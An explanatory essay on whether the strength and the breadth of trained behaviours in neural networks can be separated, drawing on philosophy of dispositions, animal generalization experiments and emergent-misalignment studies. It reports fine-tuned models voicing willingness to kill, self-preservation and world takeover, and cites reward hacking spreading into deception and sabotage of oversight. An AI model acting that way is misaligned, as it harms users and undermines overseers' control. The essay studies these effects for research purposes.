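# Whether the Strength and the Breadth of a Learned Behaviour in a Neural Network Are Separable

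## What strength and breadth mean, and what would make them separable

Training gives a neural network tendencies, such as labelling certain photographs "cat", refusing certain requests, or writing code in a certain style. Philosophers and psychologists call such tendencies dispositions, and the word fits trained networks well enough. A trained disposition's strength is how reliably or how decisively the behaviour appears on inputs like those in the training data. Its breadth is how far the behaviour extends to other inputs. Developers often want to set the two independently. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes wants it to refuse those firmly but still help with questions about fireworks. Training may allow this, or strength and breadth may be the same process measured on different inputs. The answer depends partly on what "separable" means.

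### Emergent misalignment

In a much-studied case of unwanted breadth, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model, on examples of insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that some of the answers expressed a willingness to kill people, a desire for self-preservation or a wish to take over the world. The training data contained nothing of the sort, and a comparison model trained on secure code did not give such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

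The measured breadth of the misalignment depends on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a selection effect, and wrote 240 sentence openings that do not lead towards a harmful reply. One begins to describe what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, completed it after training on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship; after training on insecure code, the speaker tracked the person down with a gun. Later measurements across many models are much more mixed on how often this happens.

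A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all tokens *j*, where *z_i* is the logit of token *i*. The program that runs the model then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

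The logits depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. Training aims to reduce a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the desired text. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, with a smaller, chosen dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned for 43 steps on 5,400 code examples, using each once.

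This procedure uses only the examples in the dataset. Its steps lower the loss on code, but they change parameters that also help produce answers about friendship. Spillover is a change in outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning data did not contain, and emergent misalignment is an alarming kind of spillover.

### Strength as a rate and as a margin

An input of the kind represented in the training data is a covered case. For the insecure-code model the covered cases are requests for code. Strength in those cases has two measures. One is a rate: ask for code a thousand times and count the insecure programs. The other is a margin, here the gap between the logit of the trained output and the logit of its best rival. (Work on classifiers also uses "margin" for the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches. That is a different quantity.)

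With only two candidate outputs, a margin *m* gives the trained output a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). A margin of 2 gives 88%, a margin of 4 gives 98.2% and a margin of 8 gives 99.97%. The margin can therefore double while the rate barely changes. If the model always picks the top-scoring token instead of sampling, any positive margin gives a rate of 100%, so the rate no longer indicates how large the margin is. A whole program is many tokens long and has no single margin of this kind, which is one reason experimenters who fine-tune language models mostly report rates or graded scores.

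### Two readings of breadth

Coverage is the share of a stated set of new cases in which the behaviour appears above a stated threshold. The figures of 20% and 6% differ because the sets of questions differ, and neither is strictly a coverage, since each is an average over questions. An average of 20% over eight questions could mean that every question gets a misaligned answer 20% of the time, or that two questions get one 80% of the time and the other six never do. At a threshold of 50%, coverage is zero in the first case and a quarter in the second.

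Relative breadth is how much the behaviour changes in new cases for a given change in covered cases. If fine-tuning raises the rate of insecure code by 80 percentage points and the rate of misaligned answers by 20, the relative breadth is 0.25. A more lightly trained model with rises of 40 and 10 points has less spillover but the same relative breadth. So "more training broadens the behaviour" can be true of coverage but false of relative breadth, and people who disagree about it may only be using different definitions of breadth.

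The scale also matters. In a toy network with one trainable weight, *w*, the margin is *w* − 4 in a covered case and *w*/2 − 4 in a new case.

| *w* | Covered margin | New-case margin | Covered rate | New-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 50% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 99.97% | 88.1% |

The relative breadth is 0.5 in every row when measured in logits. When measured in rates, it is about 0.21 at *w* = 4, 0.5 at *w* = 8 and 0.88 at *w* = 12. Between the last two rows, the covered rate rises by less than two percentage points while the new-case rate rises by 38. A plot of the rates alone would therefore show the behaviour becoming strong first and broad later, even though a single number determined both throughout.

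### Four senses of "separable"

The claim that strength and breadth are separable could mean any of the following.

1. The definitions are independent: a value for strength does not by itself fix a value for breadth.
2. Measurements can tell the two apart, so that an observer can say which of them has changed.
3. An intervention can move one while the other is held where it was.
4. Different parts of the network carry them.

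Strength and breadth can be separable in one sense but not in the next, as small variations on the toy network show. Suppose first that the only available test is the share of harmful outputs in a mixed pool of coding requests and everyday questions. The definitions are still independent, so strength and breadth remain separable in the first sense, but they are not separable in the second, because a rise in the pooled score could come from more strength, more breadth or both.

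If the observer now scores the coding requests and the everyday questions separately, they can tell strength from breadth. The third sense still fails, because *w* is the only thing that training can change and every change in *w* moves both margins.

Suppose instead that the network has two weights, *a* and *b*, with a covered margin of −4 + *a* + *b* and a new-case margin of −4 + *a* − *b*. At *a* = 4 and *b* = 4, the covered margin is 4 and the new-case margin is −4. Changing the weights to *a* = 8 and *b* = 0 leaves the covered margin at 4 but raises the new-case margin to 4, which increases the new-case rate from 1.8% to 98.2%. This intervention changes breadth while keeping strength fixed, so the third sense holds. The fourth fails if "parts" means single weights, because both weights affect both margins and neither is specific to breadth. If a part may be a combination of weights,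 the fourth sense holds too, because *a* + *b* determines the covered margin and *a* − *b* determines the new-case margin. The definition of a part matters for real networks because researchers often look for directions or subspaces among the parameters and seldom expect each weight to have a single function.

The third sense is easy to claim too early. In one run, Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no statistically significant loss of alignment up to that point. This result is useful to anyone who wants the skill without the misalignment, and it depends on measuring the two separately. But stopping early only sets the amount of training. Even a network with one weight could show the same pattern if little enough of each change reached the new cases. Better evidence would come from a matched-strength comparison,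 which takes models with equal rates of the behaviour on inputs from the training data's subject area (in-domain) and compares their rates on inputs from another area (out-of-domain). Even then, models with equal in-domain rates near 100% can have unequal margins.

Definitions and measurements describe a behaviour, while interventions and parts help explain its causes. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) makes a similar distinction for personality. It treats "Mary is arrogant" as a statement that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period, relative to a norm. The statement summarizes her conduct and gives some basis for predicting more of it. But it does not explain any of the acts, just as calling a glass brittle does not explain why it shattered the way its molecular structure would. A count of acts also does not distinguish strength from breadth.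 Someone who is constantly domineering at work but never at home can have the same count as someone who is occasionally domineering everywhere. The paper defines further indices, including one for "situational scope".

### When strength is already a kind of breadth

One prominent philosophical account of dispositions casts doubt on separability even in the first sense, which seems the easiest of the four to satisfy because it requires only independent definitions.

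The traditional analysis ties a disposition to a single conditional, so that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raise several problems for such analyses. One is that dispositions come in degrees, while a conditional is either true or false. A champagne glass, for example, is more fragile than a tumbler. Another problem is the Achilles' heel. Suppose a sturdy concrete block would shatter if dropped on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. The conditional about that drop is true, but the block is not fragile.

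Their remedy, which they had also proposed in a 2007 paper, is to count cases. Each case is one way the triggering condition could come about, specified in every detail that is causally relevant to the response. An object has the disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of all such cases, and context helps determine what proportion is suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that one object is then more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases. The block would break in very few, so it is not fragile.

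On this account, for a disposition to be stronger is for it to show itself in more cases. Manley and Wasserman also allow for dispositions with no particular trigger, such as that of a loquacious person, who talks whether happy or sad, alone or in company. For these, the relevant cases are situations of any kind. Calling a fine-tuned model "misaligned", with no condition attached, seems to ascribe a disposition of this sort. Calling it *strongly* misaligned would then mean that it behaves badly in a large share of all situations. Strong but narrow misalignment would be a contradiction, and the first sense of separability would fail.

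The argument has less force once someone specifies the covered cases. The proportion of coding requests that yield insecure code and the proportion of everyday questions that yield a threat are separate numbers, and no definition links them. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* gives a parallel. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, yet in fewer than 1% of all situations, because in most of them it is safe in a cupboard. Only the set of cases differs between the two figures. Strength is still a proportion, but the proportion in one set of cases does not determine the proportion in another.

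Cases are hard to count when there are infinitely many of them, as with the ways to drop a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparing proportions of infinite sets requires a non-arbitrary standard of size, which is hard to supply. Evaluators of language models face a practical version of this problem. They choose which cases to count by writing a list of questions, and a different list can give 6% where the old one gave 20%.

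Another reply, which does not depend on naming the cases, is that a response can vary in degree within a single case, and no count of cases captures that. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every possible drop, and quotes Manley and Wasserman as granting that a very high chance of breaking in a given case should count for more than a moderately high one. Her solution is to divide the cases more finely, until each is a complete possible world in which the object either breaks or does not. A 99% chance then becomes a proportion of worlds, so strength is again a count of cases. The same approach works for a language model that samples its answers. If every random draw is its own case, a response with a probability of 20% occurs in a fifth of the draws.

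Counting works less well for the response itself. In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) observes that things break into two pieces or many, quickly or slowly, and counting how often they break leaves those differences out. Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* describes grading dispositions by closeness instead. On this account, an object is more fragile if it would break in circumstances closer to some reference point, however many such circumstances there are.

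The logit margin is the network's counterpart to a difference of degree within one case. If the program always picks the top-scoring token, margins of 1 and 6 give the same output on the same prompt every time, so counting outputs on that prompt cannot distinguish them. A defender of the proportional account could also count outputs on slightly altered prompts, expecting the larger margin to survive more of the alterations. That may well be true, but it depends on how quickly the network's scores change as the input changes, so it does not follow from the definition of a margin.

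## How a learned response falls off away from its training cases

Psychologists have long measured how quickly an animal's learned response changes as stimuli become less like the one used in training. They train the animal to respond to one stimulus, test it with others, and plot its response against how much each differs from the original. This curve is called a generalization gradient.

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published some of the first gradients for pigeons in 1956. For one gradient, the birds first earned food by pecking at a patch of yellowish-green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and then saw patches of other colours. They pecked at these too, but their rate of pecking declined in proportion to the difference in wavelength, according to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958). In *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*, Honig and Urcuioli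 (1981) reviewed the first 25 years of the large literature that followed.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, found similar gradients in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses. They suggest that these patterns come from general properties of nervous systems, or that evolution has few ways of coping with novelty. Neither explanation guarantees that artificial networks behave the same way, but the animal experiments show what kinds of change to look for.

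### Height and width

For qualities such as colour, Ghirlanda and Enquist concluded that a bell-shaped Gaussian curve describes the gradient better than the exponential curve that other researchers had often proposed. The simplest Gaussian model is

response = *a*·exp(−*d*²/2*l*²)

where *d* is the distance from the trained stimulus, *a* is the height of the curve and *l* is its width. At a distance of *l* the response is 61% of its peak, and at 2*l* it is 14%.

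The height *a* is the strength of the response in the covered case. Dividing the formula by *a* leaves exp(−*d*²/2*l*²), so at any given distance *d*, the width *l* alone determines the response as a fraction of the peak. If the animal did not respond to anything before training, this fraction is also the relative breadth.

Coverage depends on both numbers. To find how far the response stays above a threshold *t*, set *a*·exp(−*d*²/2*l*²) equal to *t*. Taking logarithms gives *d*²/2*l*² = ln(*a*/*t*), so the covered radius is

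*r* = *l*·√(2 ln(*a*/*t*))

as long as *a* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 1 and *l* = 1, raising *a* from 2 to 4 widens the radius from 1.18 to 1.67. The response now reaches 41% further, although *l* has not changed and the response at every distance is the same fraction of the peak as before. Another doubling, to *a* = 8, extends the radius only to 2.04, because a Gaussian falls off more and more steeply in its tail.

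Coverage therefore grows with *a* while relative breadth stays the same. Strengthening a behaviour in the model without spreading it requires a smaller *l*. For example, doubling *a* from 2 to 4 while keeping the radius at 1.18 requires reducing *l* from 1 to 0.71.

### Why one threshold cannot identify breadth

If an evaluator finds that the covered radius has grown from 1.18 to 1.67, the height may have doubled, or it may have stayed at 2 while the width increased to 1.41.

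| Distance from trained case | Before (*a* = 2, *l* = 1) | Taller (*a* = 4, *l* = 1) | Wider (*a* = 2, *l* = 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.43 | 1.56 |
| 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The taller and wider curves cross the threshold of 1 at the same distance, so any pass-or-fail test at that threshold gives them the same score, however many cases it includes. Evaluators of language models often grade each answer, apply a cutoff and report the share of answers beyond it. That share could rise because the curve became taller, wider or both.

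Graded responses remove the ambiguity. At distance 1 the taller curve gives 2.43 and the wider one 1.56, but at distance 2.5 the taller curve gives 0.18 and the wider one 0.42. Measurements at two distances are enough in principle to find *l*, because the logarithm of the response is linear in *d*², with a slope of −1/(2*l*²). Between distances 0 and 1, the logarithm drops by 0.5 for the taller curve, which gives *l* = 1, and by 0.25 for the wider curve, which gives *l* = 1.41. Real measurements are noisy, so an experimenter would want more than two.

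An evaluator can also distinguish the two curves with pass/fail data by counting passes at more than one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the taller curve covers a radius of 2.04 and the wider one 2.35. The evaluator can instead combine the original count with a score on the trained case, where the taller curve scores 4 and the wider one 2. This score must be graded, because both curves would pass a pass/fail test there.

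### What more training does to the curve

Experimenters plot gradients in two ways. An absolute gradient shows the raw responses, such as pecks or seconds of digging. A relative gradient shows each response as a percentage of the response to the trained stimulus. If training only increased *a*, the absolute gradient would rise and the relative one would not change. If training also reduced *l*, the relative gradient would become steeper.

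Cleland, Narla and Boudadi (2009), in *Multiple Learning Parameters Differentially Regulate Olfactory Generalization*, taught mice to dig for a sugar pellet in scented sand. Each mouse had 3, 6 or 12 trials with one odour. They then timed how long each mouse dug in unrewarded dishes that smelled of the trained odour, a chemically similar one or an unrelated one. More training increased digging for all three odours, but proportionally most for the trained one, so the relative gradient sharpened. Cleland and colleagues say that Guttman and Kalish had found the same pattern with hue.

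Cleland and colleagues conclude that learning narrows the range of odours from which a mouse expects the reward. But even with *l* constant, the relative gradient would sharpen if the learned curve sat on top of a general willingness to dig in anything scented. Under standard conditions, the mice dug for about 14 seconds at the trained odour and 6 at the unrelated one. Suppose those 6 seconds are background and the other 8 are the height of the learned curve. If training doubled the height to 16 and raised the background to 8, the mice would dig for 24 seconds at the trained odour and 8 at the unrelated one. Digging at the unrelated odour, as a share of the peak, would fall from 43% to 33% with no change in *l*.

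Two other experiments by the same group are harder to explain this way. Mice that received pure sucrose pellets dug longer for the trained odour than mice whose pellets were only a quarter sucrose, but the two groups did not differ significantly for any other odour. Making the odours a hundred times more concentrated increased digging for the trained odour and reduced it for all the others. An increase in *a* alone would have raised the whole curve in both experiments.

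These results suggest that strength and breadth are separable in the third sense, since a better reward increased strength apparently without changing breadth, but the evidence is modest. The reward experiment used 17 mice and could have missed a small effect on the other odours. Cleland and colleagues also ran the three manipulations as separate experiments, so they could not test statistically whether the effects differed. In the concentration experiment, they raised the concentration of the test odours as well as the trained one, which may simply have made the odours easier to tell apart.

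Results from pigeons have been less consistent. Walker and Branch (1998), in *Effects of Variable-Interval Value and Amount of Training on Stimulus Generalization*, trained birds to peck at a light of 501 nanometres. Food became available at unpredictable intervals averaging either 30 or 240 seconds. On the 30-second schedule, gradients after more than 30 sessions were nearly identical to those after 10. On the 240-second schedule, the longer training raised the absolute gradient and made the relative gradient slightly flatter, whereas the mice's had become sharper.

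In *Generalization gradients obtained after continuous reinforcement of an operant response*, pigeons received 60, 150 or 300 food rewards, one for every peck at a vertical line. Neither the slope of the gradient nor the number of responses differed significantly between the groups. The gradient may have stopped changing before the first test, which would also help to explain why mice with only 3 to 12 trials showed clearer changes. An experiment that tests a behaviour only after it has levelled off can easily miss a link between strength and breadth.

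The schedule of rewards may matter as much as the amount of training. Hearst, Koresko and Poppen (1964), in *Stimulus generalization and the response-reinforcement contingency*, found much flatter generalization gradients when the average wait for food was long rather than short. Walker and Branch found no such difference after ten sessions with either coloured lights or tilted lines.

The relative gradient can also become flatter without any increase in *l*. Suppose a bird pecks only to the extent that its learned tendency exceeds 1, so that the observed response is *a*·exp(−*d*²/2*l*²) − 1, or zero where that would be negative. If *l* stays at 1 and the height *a* rises from 2 to 4, the response at distance 1 rises from 21% to 48% of the peak.

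If this is how pecking works, weakening a response should make its relative gradient steeper. *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS* reports a test of 30 pigeons trained to peck at a vertical line. Some then had a concentrated block of trials in which the line appeared but pecking brought no food. Their relative gradients were reliably steeper than those of birds without these trials. Either a drop in height alone or a real narrowing could explain the result. The same ambiguity arises with language models whenever the reported score is not proportional to the underlying tendency, as when logits are converted into probabilities.

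A gradient that changes shape while its peak stays the same would be better evidence of a change in width. *On the acquisition and measurement of stimulus control in pigeons* reports one. The birds trained with a green light for varying numbers of days, then learned to peck at a line tilted at 45 degrees. Among birds that saw the stimulus for two seconds at a time, more days with the green light flattened the gradient around the line but did not change the number of pecks at the line itself. Showing the stimulus continuously flattened the gradient and also increased pecking at the line. The paper infers that the slope of the gradient and the response to the trained stimulus reflect different processes.

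This is close to a matched-strength comparison, with breadth changing while strength stays the same. The change in breadth came from what the birds had learned beforehand, so it does not show that ordinary training changes the two independently. In a neural network, whether further training alters *l* as well as *a* depends on whether it changes the network's internal features.

### Where the simple model breaks down

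The formula assumes one training case, one scale of distance and a fixed threshold. It also assumes a Gaussian shape, which affects how much farther a stronger response reaches. With an exponential gradient, *a*·exp(−*d*/*l*), the covered radius is *l*·ln(*a*/*t*). If *l* and *t* are both 1, raising *a* from 2 to 4 doubles this radius from 0.69 to 1.39, whereas the same change increased the Gaussian radius by 41%. If a response stopped abruptly at a fixed distance, making it stronger would not extend it.

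Training sets usually contain many cases. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that when an animal has learned to respond to several neighbouring stimuli, its response curve is a stretched bell. An experimenter who fitted a single Gaussian to that curve would find a large *l* and might conclude that the animal generally spreads its responses widely, when the spread came from the choice of training cases. Cleland and colleagues trained their mice on the same chemical every time, so a narrow gradient matched the animals' experience. They expect that training on varied scents with the same reward could widen it. If they are right, adding variety to the examples could widen the gradient, while adding more examples could narrow it.

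The response does not always peak at the training case either. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of a certain length and then responded significantly more strongly to a panel twice as long. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that this is common when the stimulus varies in intensity, as with a louder sound or a brighter light. The response often keeps rising in one direction, and some new stimuli produce a considerably stronger response than the familiar ones. In such cases, strength measured on the training cases underestimates the response to those new stimuli, and no choice of *a* and *l* in the formula can correct for it.

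The threshold for producing the trained output may also move. A language model that always picks the top-scoring token produces the trained output when that output's logit exceeds the highest competing logit. Fine-tuning changes the competing logit too, and may change it by different amounts on different prompts. The range of prompts that produce the trained output can therefore grow or shrink even where that output's own logit has stayed the same.

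Distance is the hardest of these assumptions to apply to prompts. An experimenter can measure a wavelength or the tilt of a line and order the test stimuli before seeing how the animal responds. Prompts have no ready-made order, so a request for a poem about fireworks might count as close to a request for a bomb recipe or far from it, and *l* has no definite value until someone chooses how to measure distance.

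## Which cases count as new depends on the measure of similarity

To measure how far a behaviour has spread, an evaluator must first decide which prompts are close to the training data and which are far from it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "similar" has no definite meaning until someone names the respect in which two things are alike.

Counting shared properties cannot show which things are more alike if any class of things counts as a property. Suppose the world contains only three prompts: a request for code, a question about friendship and a question about the weather. The first two share exactly two properties, belonging to that pair and belonging to the trio. Every other pair also shares two. With *n* things, each pair shares 2^(*n*−2) properties, so all pairs are equally alike by this measure. Quine (1969) gave a similar argument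 and concluded that the hard part is settling what to count as a property.

If only important properties count towards similarity, similarity depends on the purposes of whoever is comparing. Goodman gives the example of suitcases at an airport, which a pilot compares by weight and a passenger by owner. Even a single physical scale may not settle which things are more similar, since middle C may sound more like the C an octave above it than like a note much closer in pitch.

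Goodman applied the same point to prediction, a subject he had treated in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Points on a straight line also lie on countless curves, so expecting the next point to be "like" the others is not enough to predict where it will be. A fine-tuning dataset also fits more than one pattern. Examples of insecure code are all code, all insecure and all bad for the user. A model trained on them could continue one pattern by writing more insecure code, or a different one by harming users in other ways.

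Goodman also thought that the word "similar" adds nothing once we say in what respect two things are similar. If we call two prompts similar in that both ask for advice, we are only saying that both ask for advice. This objection is less damaging to a graded measure, which can rank hundreds of prompts when no single property would. Goodman allowed that a map of sensory qualities could serve as a standard if several laboratory methods agreed on it, but he thought the experiments would create the measure rather than discover it.

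### Distances inferred from behaviour

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a way to make such maps. He placed stimuli in a "psychological space", arranged so that the probability of a learned response carrying over from one stimulus to another depends only on the distance between them. He found that this probability decays approximately exponentially with distance. If the probability is e^(−*d*), it is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

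*The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) explains how the method obtains the distances. Experimenters rank pairs of stimuli by how often people or animals confuse them. Multidimensional scaling then arranges points representing the stimuli in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between them match the ranking as closely as possible. This procedure assumes that confusion decreases with distance, but not that the decrease is exponential.

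A Gaussian fits many datasets better than an exponential, as Ghirlanda and Enquist found for animals. Chater and Vitányi suggest that the Gaussian appears when subjects have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and the exponential when they do not.

*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 in each group. Some people had rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted the results with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise. The method could have failed, because it had to fit 7,140 pairs in each group with only four coordinates per picture.

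The two kinds of rating agreed less well with each other. Their correlation was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Judged similarity therefore accounted for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in how readily people extended the enzyme from one vegetable to another. Noisy ratings explain some of the disagreement, but a map drawn from one task does not fully predict the ratings in the other.

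A leading model that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths published in 2001 uses hypotheses instead of distances. Each hypothesis is a set of cases that might share the learned property. The learner expects a new case to have the property to the extent that probable hypotheses include that case.

Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about when harmful answers occur. The narrow hypothesis is that they occur for all 10 possible coding requests and no others, and the broad one is that they occur for all 100 possible requests of any kind. The learner then sees a harmful answer to a coding request. If this example was drawn at random from the requests that get harmful answers, its probability is 1/10 under the narrow hypothesis and 1/100 under the broad one. The probability of the broad hypothesis therefore falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A second coding example reduces it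 to 1/101, or about 1%. But a single harmful answer to a cooking request would rule out the narrow hypothesis and raise the probability of the broad one to 100%.

More examples of one kind therefore make this learner expect less spread, whereas a learner that stored every example and added up the gradients around them would expect more. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) note in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of categorization and of generalization make qualitatively different predictions. The Bayesian result also depends on how the examples arise. If an experimenter chose the coding requests before looking at the answers, both hypotheses would predict the data equally well, and the probability of the broad one would stay at 50%.

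Fine-tuning a network is not necessarily equivalent to either calculation. The Bayesian model is still useful here because it shows explicitly how a learner's judgments of similarity depend on its list of hypotheses.

### Measures for a language model

The simplest measure of similarity between prompts compares their words. "How should I treat a burn?" and "How should I treat a tenant?" have five of their six words in common, while "What helps scalded skin?" has none in common with either. Sorting by topic instead groups the questions about burns and scalds, since both are medical. Topic labels are easy to understand, but they reflect human categories, and a network may group prompts differently.

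An evaluator can also compare activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Two prompts are close on this measure if they produce similar activations. Soligo (2025), who studies emergent misalignment, says that the main pathway for activations in the language model Qwen-14B has 5,120 dimensions. The comparison depends on which layer, or stage of processing, the evaluator chooses. In one 48-layer model, Soligo found that adding a "misalignment" direction to the activations had the most effect in layers 20 to 28. Distances in a much earlier layer might have little to do with whether misalignment spreads.

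The gradient kernel measures how a small training step on one prompt changes the model's output for another. It is the similarity measure most directly tied to spillover, but computing it requires access to the model's parameters, and its value depends on which output the evaluator chooses to measure.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on harmful medical advice and then measures how often the model produces harmful output across four topics and three tasks.

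| Topic | Giving advice | Writing code | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40% (trained) | 0% | 0% |
| Money | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Friendship | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 40% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 20%, the behaviour covers all three new topics when the task is giving advice, but neither of the new tasks when the topic is medicine. Coverage is therefore 100% by topic, 0% by task, and 27% over all 11 untrained combinations. If the model's activations are alike for all requests for advice, an evaluator who measures similarity by them would conclude that the behaviour appears only in cases similar to the trained one.

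The choice also affects strength. If the covered cases are requests for medical advice, strength is 40%. If they are all medical requests, strength is the average of the top row, or 13%. If they are all requests for advice, they include questions about money and friendship, and the behaviour has not spread. Strength and breadth are therefore separable in the first sense only after someone has decided which cases are covered.

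### What "broad" means in emergent misalignment

A real dispute about emergent misalignment resembles this example. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes three new fine-tuning datasets. Small models trained on them gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier models. One of the datasets contains bad medical advice, and models trained on it also give harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine.

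In a forum discussion of these results, Peter Johnson objected that the new datasets required less generalisation. Earlier models had to generalise from insecure code to bad relationship advice, whereas the new ones started from bad medical advice, which is also advice given in English in reply to a person's question. He took the results to show that misalignment spreads readily across topics but hardly across domains, and that generalisation from code is hard to achieve.

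Soligo, one of the two lead authors, replied that the answer depends on what "broad" means. She and her colleagues use "domain" for a category of meaning, so they consider it a large step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband, even though both are advice. As a clearer case, she cited OpenAI work in which training on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) also increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

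Others have tried to settle the definition of emergent misalignment. jfpio argues in *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* that bad financial advice from a model trained on risky finance may be narrow harmfulness, and that "broad" should require failures in other domains and of other kinds. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes several levels of generalization and uses them to exclude some results from emergent misalignment.

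Much of the disagreement would disappear if each side reported rates by topic and by task, as in the table above. Johnson also makes the factual claim that misalignment spreads less from code to advice than from advice to advice. The rates of 6% and 40% fit that claim but do not establish it, because the datasets may differ in how strongly they train harmful behaviour as well as in how close they are to the test questions. A matched-strength comparison would help separate these explanations.

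### Does behaviour fade with semantic distance?

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested models at several semantic distances from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations. They asked the models direct political questions and broader questions about worldview, and gave them a separate task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift weakened with semantic distance but still affected the models' behaviour on the gender-bias task.

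The other experiment trained models on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to present chosen claims as facts. The claims concerned factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of illness. Training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but did not affect their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

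That reading is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in subject, training text format and downstream tasks. Conversations about politics may already contain attitudes to gender. If so, the gender-bias task was closer to the training text than it looks. A cleaner test would train one model on conversations and another on documents, with both expressing the same view of factory farming, then give both models the same task.

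Sorting beliefs into "related" and "unrelated" can also predict the spread of a learned change differently in different models. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used synthetic documents to train two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In the smaller model, related beliefs consistently changed in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same changed too. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs stayed the same more reliably, but related ones did not always change much.

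If breadth were a single property of a trained model, success on one out-of-domain test should predict success on others. In-domain performance alone could produce this pattern, since a model that is better at the trained task will often be better at every version of it. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) controls statistically for in-domain performance.

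The researchers fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model learned from at most 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. At many points during training, the researchers measured accuracy on the training dataset's own test (in-domain) and on seven others (out-of-domain). They then predicted each out-of-domain score from the in-domain score at the same point and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If the prediction was 70% and the model scored 75%, the remainder was +5 points. They checked whether the remainders for different tests rose and fell together.

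They found no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The final scores also vary. They are accuracies averaged over three runs for the largest model in each family, after training on SNLI, and chance is 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
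| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are almost equally accurate in-domain, yet OPT does much better on SciTail, which comes from science questions, and OLMo2 does much better on PAWS. No single ordering of the tests by distance from SNLI would fit both models' scores. The models may have differed on these tests before fine-tuning, so the scores may not reflect only how far the fine-tuning spread. The study also covers only one kind of task, and it uses so few examples and runs that chance could hide a modest shared tendency. Even so, it gives little support to using one out-of-domain score to measure breadth in general.

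### Avoiding a circular definition

One response is to derive the measure from the network. If people's categories predict spread badly, the gradient kernel might predict it better, since it is based on how the model learns. But the claim that "behaviour spreads to near cases" then risks becoming true by definition.

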